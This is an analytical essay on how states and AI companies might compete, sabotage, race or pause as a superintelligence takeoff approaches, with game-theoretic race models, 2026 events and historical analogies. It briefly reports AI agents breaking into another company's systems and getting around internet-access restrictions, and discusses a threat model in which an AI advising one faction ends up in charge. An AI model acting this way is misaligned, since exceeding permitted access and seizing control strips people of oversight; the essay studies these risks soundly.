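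The mildest steps may also fail as warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage works without attribution, and also that early sabotage serves as a warning to the leader that it has gone too far. The leader can get this warning only if it recognises the sabotage and knows what provoked it. If it thinks its equipment broke down, or blames the wrong country, the damage may slow the project, but the leader misses the warning.

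Delaney later estimated for IAPS how likely the whole process is. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent.

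These figures are one researcher's judgements, and he notes that China may be less willing to act if it expects the United States to fight back. Takeoff speed could change the result considerably. If takeoff were too fast, China might not see the danger in time. If it were too slow, China might expect to keep up by following closely or stealing models, and so have no need for sabotage. For example, if the first figure dropped to 40 percent and the others stayed the same, the total would be about 14 percent.

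### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI programmes, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society better able to withstand AI-related attacks and accidents. He considers this resilience the most important part. It includes stronger computer security, protection for critical infrastructure and preparation for disasters. He also wants to preserve the ability to retaliate, which he considers the real source of nuclear peace.

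Mazarr bases his plan on a different forecast, in which superintelligence emerges through many small steps and at different times in different fields. Discoveries will need testing and new products will need factories, so he doubts that one country will suddenly be able to dominate the other. He thinks a series of smaller dangers is more likely, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen. Threatening to destroy another country's data centres would do little about these dangers.

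Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts don't think China is approaching a moment of profound disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual and think adopting AI matters as much as having the most advanced models. He admits that this could change if a single clear threshold appeared.

His strategy therefore suits a slow takeoff with a narrow lead, where each side can reasonably expect to keep up. With a wide lead, the follower can't obtain the equality he recommends just by investing more. And if both countries invest heavily to avoid falling behind, each may see the other's effort as an attempt to get ahead. In a fast takeoff, resilience would still reduce the damage, but a government would have the strongest reason to break a promise not to attack.

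### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller designed RAND's AGI Rideout strategy to make preventive attacks less tempting by making them less effective. It has two parts, a resilient AI industry and counters to rivals' new weapons, both inspired by the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. They don't try to win the AI race or limit its pace, and they want the strategy to work however AI develops.

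In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller describes three ways a state can avert an attack on its AI. It can make the attack likely to fail, threaten retaliation, or offer rewards that make peace more attractive. Threatening retaliation works poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish, whereas better protection doesn't require identifying the attacker.

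Suppose a rival plans to erase a seven-month lead by destroying 78 percent of the leader's computing power. If the leader has put a third of its chips where the attack can't reach them, and the rival destroys 78 percent of the rest, the leader loses 52 percent of the total. By the same rough estimate as before, that delays the leader by about three and a half months. The rival would face the same risk of war for half the delay, and the leader would still be ahead.

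MAIM and Rideout therefore give opposite advice about data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja want them to remain vulnerable because they think a secretive, heavily fortified race would cause panic, while Frelinger and Mueller want them to survive an attack. If a rival mainly fears what the leader will do with superintelligence, protecting the leader's data centres doesn't reduce that fear and might push the rival towards a larger attack. The rival would feel safer only if its own defences could survive whatever the leader built.

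Resilience measures, such as dispersed data centres and spare equipment, work without warning. If built in time, they protect a project whether takeoff lasts three weeks or four years. Countering new weapons is harder to prepare for, because defenders first have to learn what the weapons do. A follower a few months behind might manage this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast takeoff with a wide lead, the leader could develop several new generations of weapons before the follower could counter the first.

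## What changes when the leading projects are close together?

A follower that is only weeks behind can still hope to win, so it has less reason to attack the leader than one with no chance of catching up, and it is more likely to race. Racing is the mildest way to contest the formation of a singleton, but a project in a hurry may skip safety work and finish first with a system that nobody can control, which would be a disaster for the loser as well as the winner.

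### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

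A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the two teams. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the follower 0.5, both know these figures, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be −0.2. The follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.7, which would be worth almost 0.7 to it. The leader's success would be worth only 0.5 to the follower, so the follower would race. The leader therefore has to take fewer precautions. At a safety level of 0.6, its score is 0.2, and the follower would have to go below 0.3 to beat it. Winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The follower gives up, and the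 leader wins with a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

In general, the leader's safety level equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Gap in capability | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% |

In this model, if the teams are exactly level, the leader takes no precautions. A close race is therefore the most dangerous kind, and the danger comes from accidents rather than war.

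The next table uses the same report's formulas to compare cases in which teams know different amounts about one another. Capabilities range from 0 to 2, and the percentages are averages over all possible gaps.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
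| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, might already be ahead, so it hesitates to take risks that could spoil a win. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader takes risks whenever a single rival is close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

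Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. One exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, having more competitors makes a weak team less likely to win.

Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 had almost no information, because they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. By 2026 researchers were ranking released models on common scales, so the leading projects knew far more about one another, though not about unreleased models.

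### How much does a small advantage decide?

In that model the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. In its model, a state that leads by g in net performance (capability minus safety) wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m·g)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the state's chance of winning is 52 percent if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50.

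Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, since cutting corners only makes sense if it is likely to change who wins. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When states can see each other's capabilities, they may find they are far apart and compete less, or find they are close and drop their precautions. In the main numerical example, with high enmity, openness was safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous above it.

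Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will think a race more decisive if they expect research to advance quickly, which connects the race models to takeoff speed. They use the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States greatly increased its spending.

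The same model covers races in which the loser's tests, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because its own caution does less to protect it. This is a realistic worry for AI, since a follower probably won't stop testing as soon as the leader succeeds.

### When would two states hold back?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two equally capable countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and accelerating. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk of catastrophe. If only one accelerates, the other still gets there first with probability x, which is less than one half.

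Suppose A is 10, B is 2, x is 0.2 and c is 2. If both countries develop at a normal pace, each can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 − 2 = 6.4, so each is tempted to accelerate. If both do, each can expect only 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries end up worse off than if neither had accelerated.

If c is 3, a country that accelerates alone gets 5.4, less than the 6 it gets if both hold back, so a mutual promise to hold back is stable. This holds whenever c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 2.4 here. But a race is also stable, because once one country accelerates, the other bears c whether or not it joins in and may as well compete for the prize.

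This last result depends on the assumption that one country's haste creates the full danger, even if the careful country wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's precautions matter, so a leader's caution makes everyone safer. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that states might behave differently if two hurried projects were more dangerous than one.

They also consider two countries that each choose a pace and keep to it for many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries benefit from ordinary AI progress. With the numbers above and c at 2, an agreement to keep to the normal pace is stable only if it gives each country more of these benefits per round than accelerating alone would. The minimum difference rises from 0.04 if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round to 3.6 if the chance is 90 percent, so countries find it harder to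 hold back when they expect the race to end sooner.

Countries that can change course between rounds could also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side cheats. That threat works only if they can detect cheating, which is why the RAND team strongly emphasizes verification.

### The case for a self-interested pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which a loss of control can be much worse than losing the race. In the 2013 model, a country that hates its rival enough is indifferent between the rival's victory and a disaster. In the 2026 model, a disaster can be several times as bad as a safe victory is good. Each state either pauses, which removes the danger, or races, which brings a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The researchers base this figure on surveys of AI experts.

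The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race in which luck plays a small part. It shows how bad a catastrophe has to be, as a multiple of the value of a safe victory, before a state prefers to pause.

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state in a level race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| A leader with an 88% chance of winning if both pause | Always pauses | 1.4 |
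| Its follower | 3.6 | 16.4 |

When the two states are level, both race if the multiple is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause and race if it doesn't. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

When the gap is wide and the multiple is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the follower races. The follower gets nothing if the leader wins, and because it is unlikely to win even if it races, it is also unlikely to cause a disaster by racing. By Roussel and colleagues' formulas, a mutual pause requires less fear of catastrophe in a level race than in an uneven one, although they describe racing as most tempting near parity.

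Sharing the benefits would help. If the loser kept 30 percent of the value of a safe victory, the figure for a level race would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the role of luck would have almost the same effect.

When both states pause in this model, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence safely, so the pause resembles very careful development more than a ban. Under a real moratorium, neither side would get superintelligence. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is wide agreement that it can be safe.

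### Slow and close

A slow takeoff gives close rivals many chances to respond to each other. They can use the time to build weapons and protect their data centres, or to negotiate and set up inspections. They can also look for allies.

Coalitions are most effective against a narrow lead. Suppose one project has 40 percent of the world's AI chips and two rivals have 30 percent each. If the rivals pool their chips, they have one and a half times as many as the leader. By the earlier estimate that each doubling of computing power is worth about three and a quarter months, this equals an advantage of about two months. But if the leader has 80 percent and the rivals have 10 percent each, the rivals together have only a quarter of the leader's chips, a disadvantage of about six and a half months.

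Two projects that formed a coalition against the leader would have to share their secrets and agree on who controls the joint system. Either could leave later with what it had learned. A third country might also prefer to join the leader in return for a share of the benefits. These problems may take years to solve, so coalitions would form mainly in slow takeoffs.

A coalition also changes the race for the teams outside it. In the table that varies information and the number of teams, going from five teams to two reduces the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 percent when every team has full information. Some of this improvement would disappear if the merger produced two hostile blocs of nearly equal strength.

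*The IAEA Solution*, a model from the Centre for the Governance of AI named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, examines a bargain between leader and follower. The follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Money would work less well, because a leader that had pulled far ahead would no longer face a threat from the follower and could stop paying. Shared technology keeps the follower able to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The bargain can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

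When winning is very valuable, such a bargain requires a moderate gap between the leader and the follower. A follower far behind can't force the leader to offer anything, and one that is almost level may prefer to try to win. Two states that are exactly equal might therefore find it harder to agree than two that are a moderate distance apart.

A bargain of this kind could lead to an agreed singleton. States might agree to let only one project develop superintelligence, or pool their work in a joint project and ban all others. The body that ran the joint project would become the highest authority in the world if it could enforce the ban against its own members. The followers could demand votes, vetoes and a share of the income while they were still close enough to the leader to have bargaining power. If they waited until the leader had pulled away, they would probably get worse terms.

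The talks might also produce a lasting balance in which two or more powers have advanced AI and can deter each other, or they might fail. A slow shift in power is easier to bargain over than a sudden one, but years of arming also bring more crises and more chances to miscalculate. We can't tell from the models which outcome is most likely, because it depends on enmity, on whether inspections work and on whether the takeoff stays slow. In the earlier growth model, most of a leader's advantage appears in the last few months of the takeoff, so states that leave the hard questions until then may have to settle them during a fast race.

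### Fast and close

In a fast takeoff, a delay of a few weeks can leave a project far behind. Suppose a project saves two weeks by skipping its safety tests. If capability doubles every four months, the project becomes about 8 percent more capable than an equally advanced rival that runs the tests. If capability doubles every three days, it becomes 25 times as capable. A laboratory that would willingly run the tests in the slower case might skip them in the faster one.

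The projects act on the takeoff speed they expect, even if they are wrong. If both expect takeoff to last three weeks, both may drop their tests. If it then lasts four years, they will have risked a disaster for an 8 percent advantage. Expecting a short takeoff also makes them less willing to cooperate, because there would be no later round in which to punish a project that broke its promise to hold back.

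Governments couldn't negotiate new rules in three weeks. They would need an agreement already in force, with inspectors inside the laboratories and a response both sides had approved in advance. A joint project would also have to exist already. The powers of its governing body would matter from the first day, since its members might have no chance to correct them.

Secrecy might reduce the danger a little. A fast takeoff would happen largely inside laboratories, so neither side would know exactly how its progress compared with the other's, and in the 2013 model this uncertainty makes teams more careful. But the effect depends on each team thinking it may well be ahead. A laboratory that suspects its rival has a much better system in-house is more likely to take risks.

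Whether two projects count as close also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Seven weeks is a small gap in a four-year takeoff, but in a three-week takeoff only a gap of days would count as close. Before the takeoff, though, neither project knows which of them will start it, so both may feel the pressure of a close race even if the winner turns out to have been far ahead.

### Can the leader spend its lead on safety?

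The race models seem to support a common argument for a wide lead. A project that is seven months ahead can stop for four months to test its systems and still be three months ahead, while one with a two-month lead would fall behind. In the 2013 model, the leader takes as many precautions as the gap allows.

In the model, the leader slows down once it is sure of winning, because extra speed gains it nothing and it has no other use for its lead. A real company could use its lead to earn more money, and a government could use it to build weapons or pull further ahead. Qian found that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, which suggests that officials may always want a little more.

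A leader also has to know how far ahead it is. Depending on the test, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro is two to eight months behind American models. A leader that relied on the eight-month estimate and paused for four months would fall two months behind if the two-month estimate was correct.

During the Cold War, the United States built long-range missiles as if it were desperately behind, although it led for at least part of that time. In 1957, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of these missiles by 1959. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that when the Americans discovered their mistake in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

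A country's lead also differs from a company's. The United States may be about seven months ahead of China, but the median model to top Epoch AI's index stayed there for only about seven weeks. An American laboratory that paused for four months would probably lose its place to another American laboratory long before China caught up. To use the national lead for safety, the American companies would have to pause together, or their government would have to make them.

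*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, finds that a weak or only moderately hostile follower usually doesn't deploy a risky technology until it has caught up. A very hostile and fairly capable follower is willing to cut corners while it is behind, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. A leader that stopped to run tests might therefore still face a disaster caused by its rival.

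A wide lead lets the leader be careful. Whether it is careful depends on what it knows and wants, and on whether the follower would accept defeat. The leader could improve its chances by offering the follower a share of the benefits, which would also reduce enmity.

### The companies in 2026

Several AI companies slowed down in 2026, even though their projects were very close together. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Press Trust of India reported a much broader pause at OpenAI, covering training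 and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access.

These pauses are hard to reconcile with a model in which evenly matched competitors take no precautions. The accidents may have hurt the companies themselves, through investigations and lost trust, in addition to the harm shared by everyone. The companies may also not have believed that a few weeks would decide the race. Two weeks is a little under a third of the time a model typically stays in first place, so losing them is a real commercial sacrifice, but a small one if the race will last for years.

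In September 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

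The part that Anthropic adopted alone delays it the least. A company that slows down alone, however, may lose its place. Earlier in the year, Semafor had reported that Anthropic would no longer promise to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, unless it had a significant lead over competitors. This resembles the 2013 model, in which a smaller gap leads to less safety. Evaluators could still make a later agreement easier by telling each company whether the others were keeping to it.

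### Washington and Beijing

The U.S. and Chinese governments began to discuss the risks without agreeing to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that they set up what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which they promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but not to limit development.

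On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

It makes sense for close rivals to share testing methods, since better tests reduce the danger without requiring either side to give up its position. But the benefit may be smaller than it looks. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states that have held back from the riskiest technologies may start deploying them once they seem safer, which can cancel or even reverse the safety gain.

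Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says Xi called for closer coordination to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. Veja's fuller account, *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, says he called for caution but described superintelligence as almost entirely positive.

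That remark counts against the argument that a moratorium is getting closer. Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration by 28 countries in 2023 and the founding of national AI safety institutes. But a pause depends on how the people in charge weigh the danger against the prize, and in November the president of the leading country still seemed to care far more about the prize.

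China's position also differs from the model, in which the follower is harder to persuade than the leader. China, the follower, asked for coordination, while the leader resisted global rules. Xi may take the danger more seriously. But China may also want its rival to slow down because China is behind, and Xi didn't publicly offer to stop his own country's development.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington brought in rules that make it harder to use some advanced chips and servers remotely. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes chips and export controls as major unresolved disputes. Access to chips is one of the most valuable things the United States could offer in exchange for Chinese restraint, so the new rules preserved a possible US concession but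 made an early deal less likely.

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both armed forces kept to this, their leaders would have more time to think in a crisis, but neither side could easily check whether the other was doing so.

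Both governments are behaving as though the race will be slow. They talk, restrict each other's access to technology and complain. Their leaders met in May, September and November and are expected to meet again in December. Governments that thought a few weeks could settle the contest would hardly wait that long between meetings. If progress suddenly sped up, the incident channel would be the part of the arrangement most likely to work fast enough, but officials still had to settle its details on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

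## What do past monopolies and strategy exercises show?

Few governments have faced a rival with a clear lead in a decisive technology, so there are only a handful of historical comparisons, and none involve AI. Strategy exercises, in which people play leaders who think somebody is about to win the AI race, provide another kind of evidence.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet Union's first test on 29 August 1949. The monopoly lasted 49 months, about seven times as long as China's current lag in AI.

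The United States took most of that time to turn its lead into military power. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg, it had 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Crews stored them in pieces, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. The arsenal reached about 170 bombs in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

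In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But the committee didn't expect the attack alone to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to seriously slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

Commenters on Grace's notes debate whether the United States could have dominated the world at this point. One thinks it could have, by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly making more. Another replies that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it. The Harmon committee's estimate supports the second view. Grace adds that even if the United States could have dominated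 the world, a small group within the country would have struggled to do so.

The Soviet Union contested the American nuclear monopoly by spying and by racing to build its own bomb. Its agents had reported on the Allied bomb project since 1941, and Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, partly because the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed on its design. The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without such help, so espionage shortened the monopoly by perhaps two or three years.

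The Soviet Union took almost no time to detect the American lead and decide to respond, and it spent nearly all of the four years after Hiroshima building its own bomb. It had that long because the American advantage also grew slowly. A leading state able to disarm the Soviet Union within a few months of Hiroshima would have won, however good the Soviet spies were.

### Why did nobody try to form a singleton?

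Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an untrusted country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of the bomb.

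Some of the most prominent calls for preventive war came after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A week later, the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet Union's nuclear sites within a week. President Truman publicly rejected preventive war as a weapon of dictators.

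The delay makes some sense militarily. The United States was too weak to use its monopoly while it had one. By 1950 it had lost the monopoly, but it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps five, so an American attack would have been far more destructive than in 1946.

Burdette and Demelash found that states are more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly, although it had more than four years to do so. There was a moral objection to killing millions of people, and the United States had also sent most of its wartime army home, while the Soviet Union still had large forces close to Western Europe. Threats achieved little too. During the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948, the United States moved bombers to Britain as a warning, but those planes couldn't carry atomic bombs,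 and the blockade continued until May 1949.

American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949, less than two months before the Soviet test, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. A more accurate estimate could have strengthened the case for an attack or made one look too dangerous. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on earlier power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, argues that uncertainty may increase the pressure to act preventively, but may also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

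In 1946, the United States proposed a single world authority for atomic energy. Under this proposal, the Baruch Plan, an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work everywhere and punished violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side would have had to trust the other during the transition, and the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans still had the weapons and the knowledge to build them.

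The American nuclear monopoly mainly shows that a wide lead can be lost when its holder is slow to turn it into lasting dominance. The Soviet Union noticed the lead, raced to close it and caught up without a war. The case is weak evidence about fast takeoffs, because bombs, unlike AI systems, can't help design their successors. The attack on Hiroshima also showed physicists everywhere that a bomb was possible, whereas an AI laboratory could keep its breakthrough secret.

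### How long have other leads lasted?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the year in which each country acquired various strategic technologies. Years are a rough measure of the gaps between countries, because events dated 1952 and 1953 could be one day or almost two years apart. The table below gives more exact dates for the two superpowers.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
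| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, late 1959 | Soviet Union, around the start of 1960 | A few months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
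| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1974–75 | 4 to 5 years |

Three of these lags depend heavily on definitions. The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 used a design that couldn't be scaled up much. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one in November 1955, which makes the lag 37 months. The first American in space made a 15-minute flight without going into orbit, and the first American to orbit did so ten months after the first Soviet cosmonaut. For missiles, the definition also determines which country was first. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, about 15 months before an American one flew its full range, but the United States put its missiles into service slightly earlier.

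America's present lead in AI is therefore not unusual. None of the leads in the table produced a singleton, but all of them arose at the pace of twentieth-century research. We can't infer from them whether a nine-month lag would still be nine months if research went ten times as fast, the question that undermined Kokotajlo's original argument.

The table also leaves out technologies in which nobody kept up. The United States had stealth combat aircraft in service in 1983, more than thirty years before China's first entered service in 2017. Kokotajlo thought a lead that long in technology in general might be enough to take over the world, but this lead covered only one kind of weapon.

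### The Spanish conquests

The usual example of a small group defeating a vast population is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532. One reader of Grace's notes says these small forces won without reinforcement or resupply from the Old World, and that this wasn't a fluke because it happened twice.

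The claim about reinforcements is misleading, at least for Mexico. Hundreds more Spaniards joined Cortés during the war, many from an expedition the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him, and ships brought more weapons. He also had tens of thousands of local allies at the siege of Tenochtitlan, mainly from peoples who hated Aztec rule. Smallpox had already killed much of the city's population, including its new emperor. In Peru, Pizarro arrived at the end of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother, and local peoples who resented the Incas fought alongside the Spanish.

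Another reader therefore objects that the Spaniards were never just a few hundred men. Kokotajlo replies that an AI would have local help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. The most useful lesson of the conquests is that local groups can side with a newcomer instead of uniting against it. The Aztecs' neighbours knew the Spaniards had arrived, and many fought for them because they expected the Spaniards to be more useful to them than the empire they already knew. A leading AI project could similarly find allies among states that fear their neighbours more than they fear the project.

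The Spanish conquests in the Americas are weak evidence that a technological lead is enough to take over. Disease did much of the damage, and no one has found a way to separate its effect from that of steel, horses and ships. Spain also took decades to consolidate control, and an Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572, forty years after Pizarro captured Atahualpa.

People also remember successful conquests more than failed ones. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the expedition to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. Only four of them reached Mexico alive. Narváez had much the same technology as Cortés, but he found no empire to capture and no large army of allies.

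### Did fear of decline cause the First World War?

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin when the strongest military power expects a deep and unavoidable decline. One of his main examples is Germany in 1914. Germany had the best army in Europe, but Russia had more people, more room for growth, and a large rearmament programme due to finish in 1917. Germany's foreign minister later recalled that in the spring of 1914 the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that Russia would be too strong in two or three years, and that Germany should fight a preventive war while it could still win.

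Copeland goes further than most historians. He thinks German leaders deliberately steered the crisis of July 1914 towards a major war and worked to make Russia look like the aggressor. Others think German leaders hoped for a small war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia and accepted the risk of a larger one. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads the responsibility among several governments. Fear of Russia's growth matters in many of these accounts, so the case that it was one cause is much stronger than the case that it was the main cause.

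If Copeland is right, 1914 contradicts the idea that a slow shift in power is safe. Germany expected Russia to overtake it over several years, which gave German leaders time to conclude they should fight now. In the simple war model, a gradual decline is peaceful because the rising state can keep making concessions. But Russia offered Germany nothing that would have made up for a stronger Russian army, and the alliances meant Germany would have to fight France as well.

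Moltke's forecast of Russian strength may also have been wrong. Russia collapsed into revolution in 1917, the year he feared, though the war was a major cause. German leaders acted on the forecast, and nobody can know whether it would have come true in peacetime.

### Comparing the cases

People are more likely to remember a power's decline if it led to war. Around 1900, Britain accepted that the United States was overtaking it, and in the late 1980s the Soviet Union gave up its empire in Eastern Europe without attacking anyone. A list of every declining power would make war look much less likely than 1914 does, but we'd still have to decide which of those declines were steep enough to resemble losing an AI race.

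The table sets out what differed between the three main cases.

| Case | Lead | Conversion into power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear monopoly | 49 months | Slow, with 13 bombs after two years | The follower spied and caught up |
| Spanish conquests | Large, in several technologies at once | Months or years to defeat the rulers, decades to finish | The other side split, and many people joined the invaders |
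| Germany in 1914 | Strongest army, but expected to be overtaken | Decline expected within about three years | On Copeland's reading, the leader attacked |

These cases differ in too many other ways for us to isolate the effect of speed or the size of the lead. The nuclear monopoly is the most useful case for studying the speed of conversion, because the lead was long and clear. We can learn something about an extreme lead from the conquests, although disease seriously complicates the comparison. German leaders' beliefs about the future were the important variable in 1914.

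None of the three cases resembles a fast takeoff, because no leader could improve its technology within weeks and then use the result to improve it again. The cases also didn't involve a weaker side that could destroy the stronger side's cities, as a nuclear-armed follower could now.

### RAND's two-hour crises

History has no example of an AI race near its end, so some researchers ask people to role-play one. Girven describes a series of RAND exercises that simulate a meeting of the committee of senior officials who advise the American president on national security. RAND ran 52 sessions across nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. At two hours per session, that is about 13 players each time.

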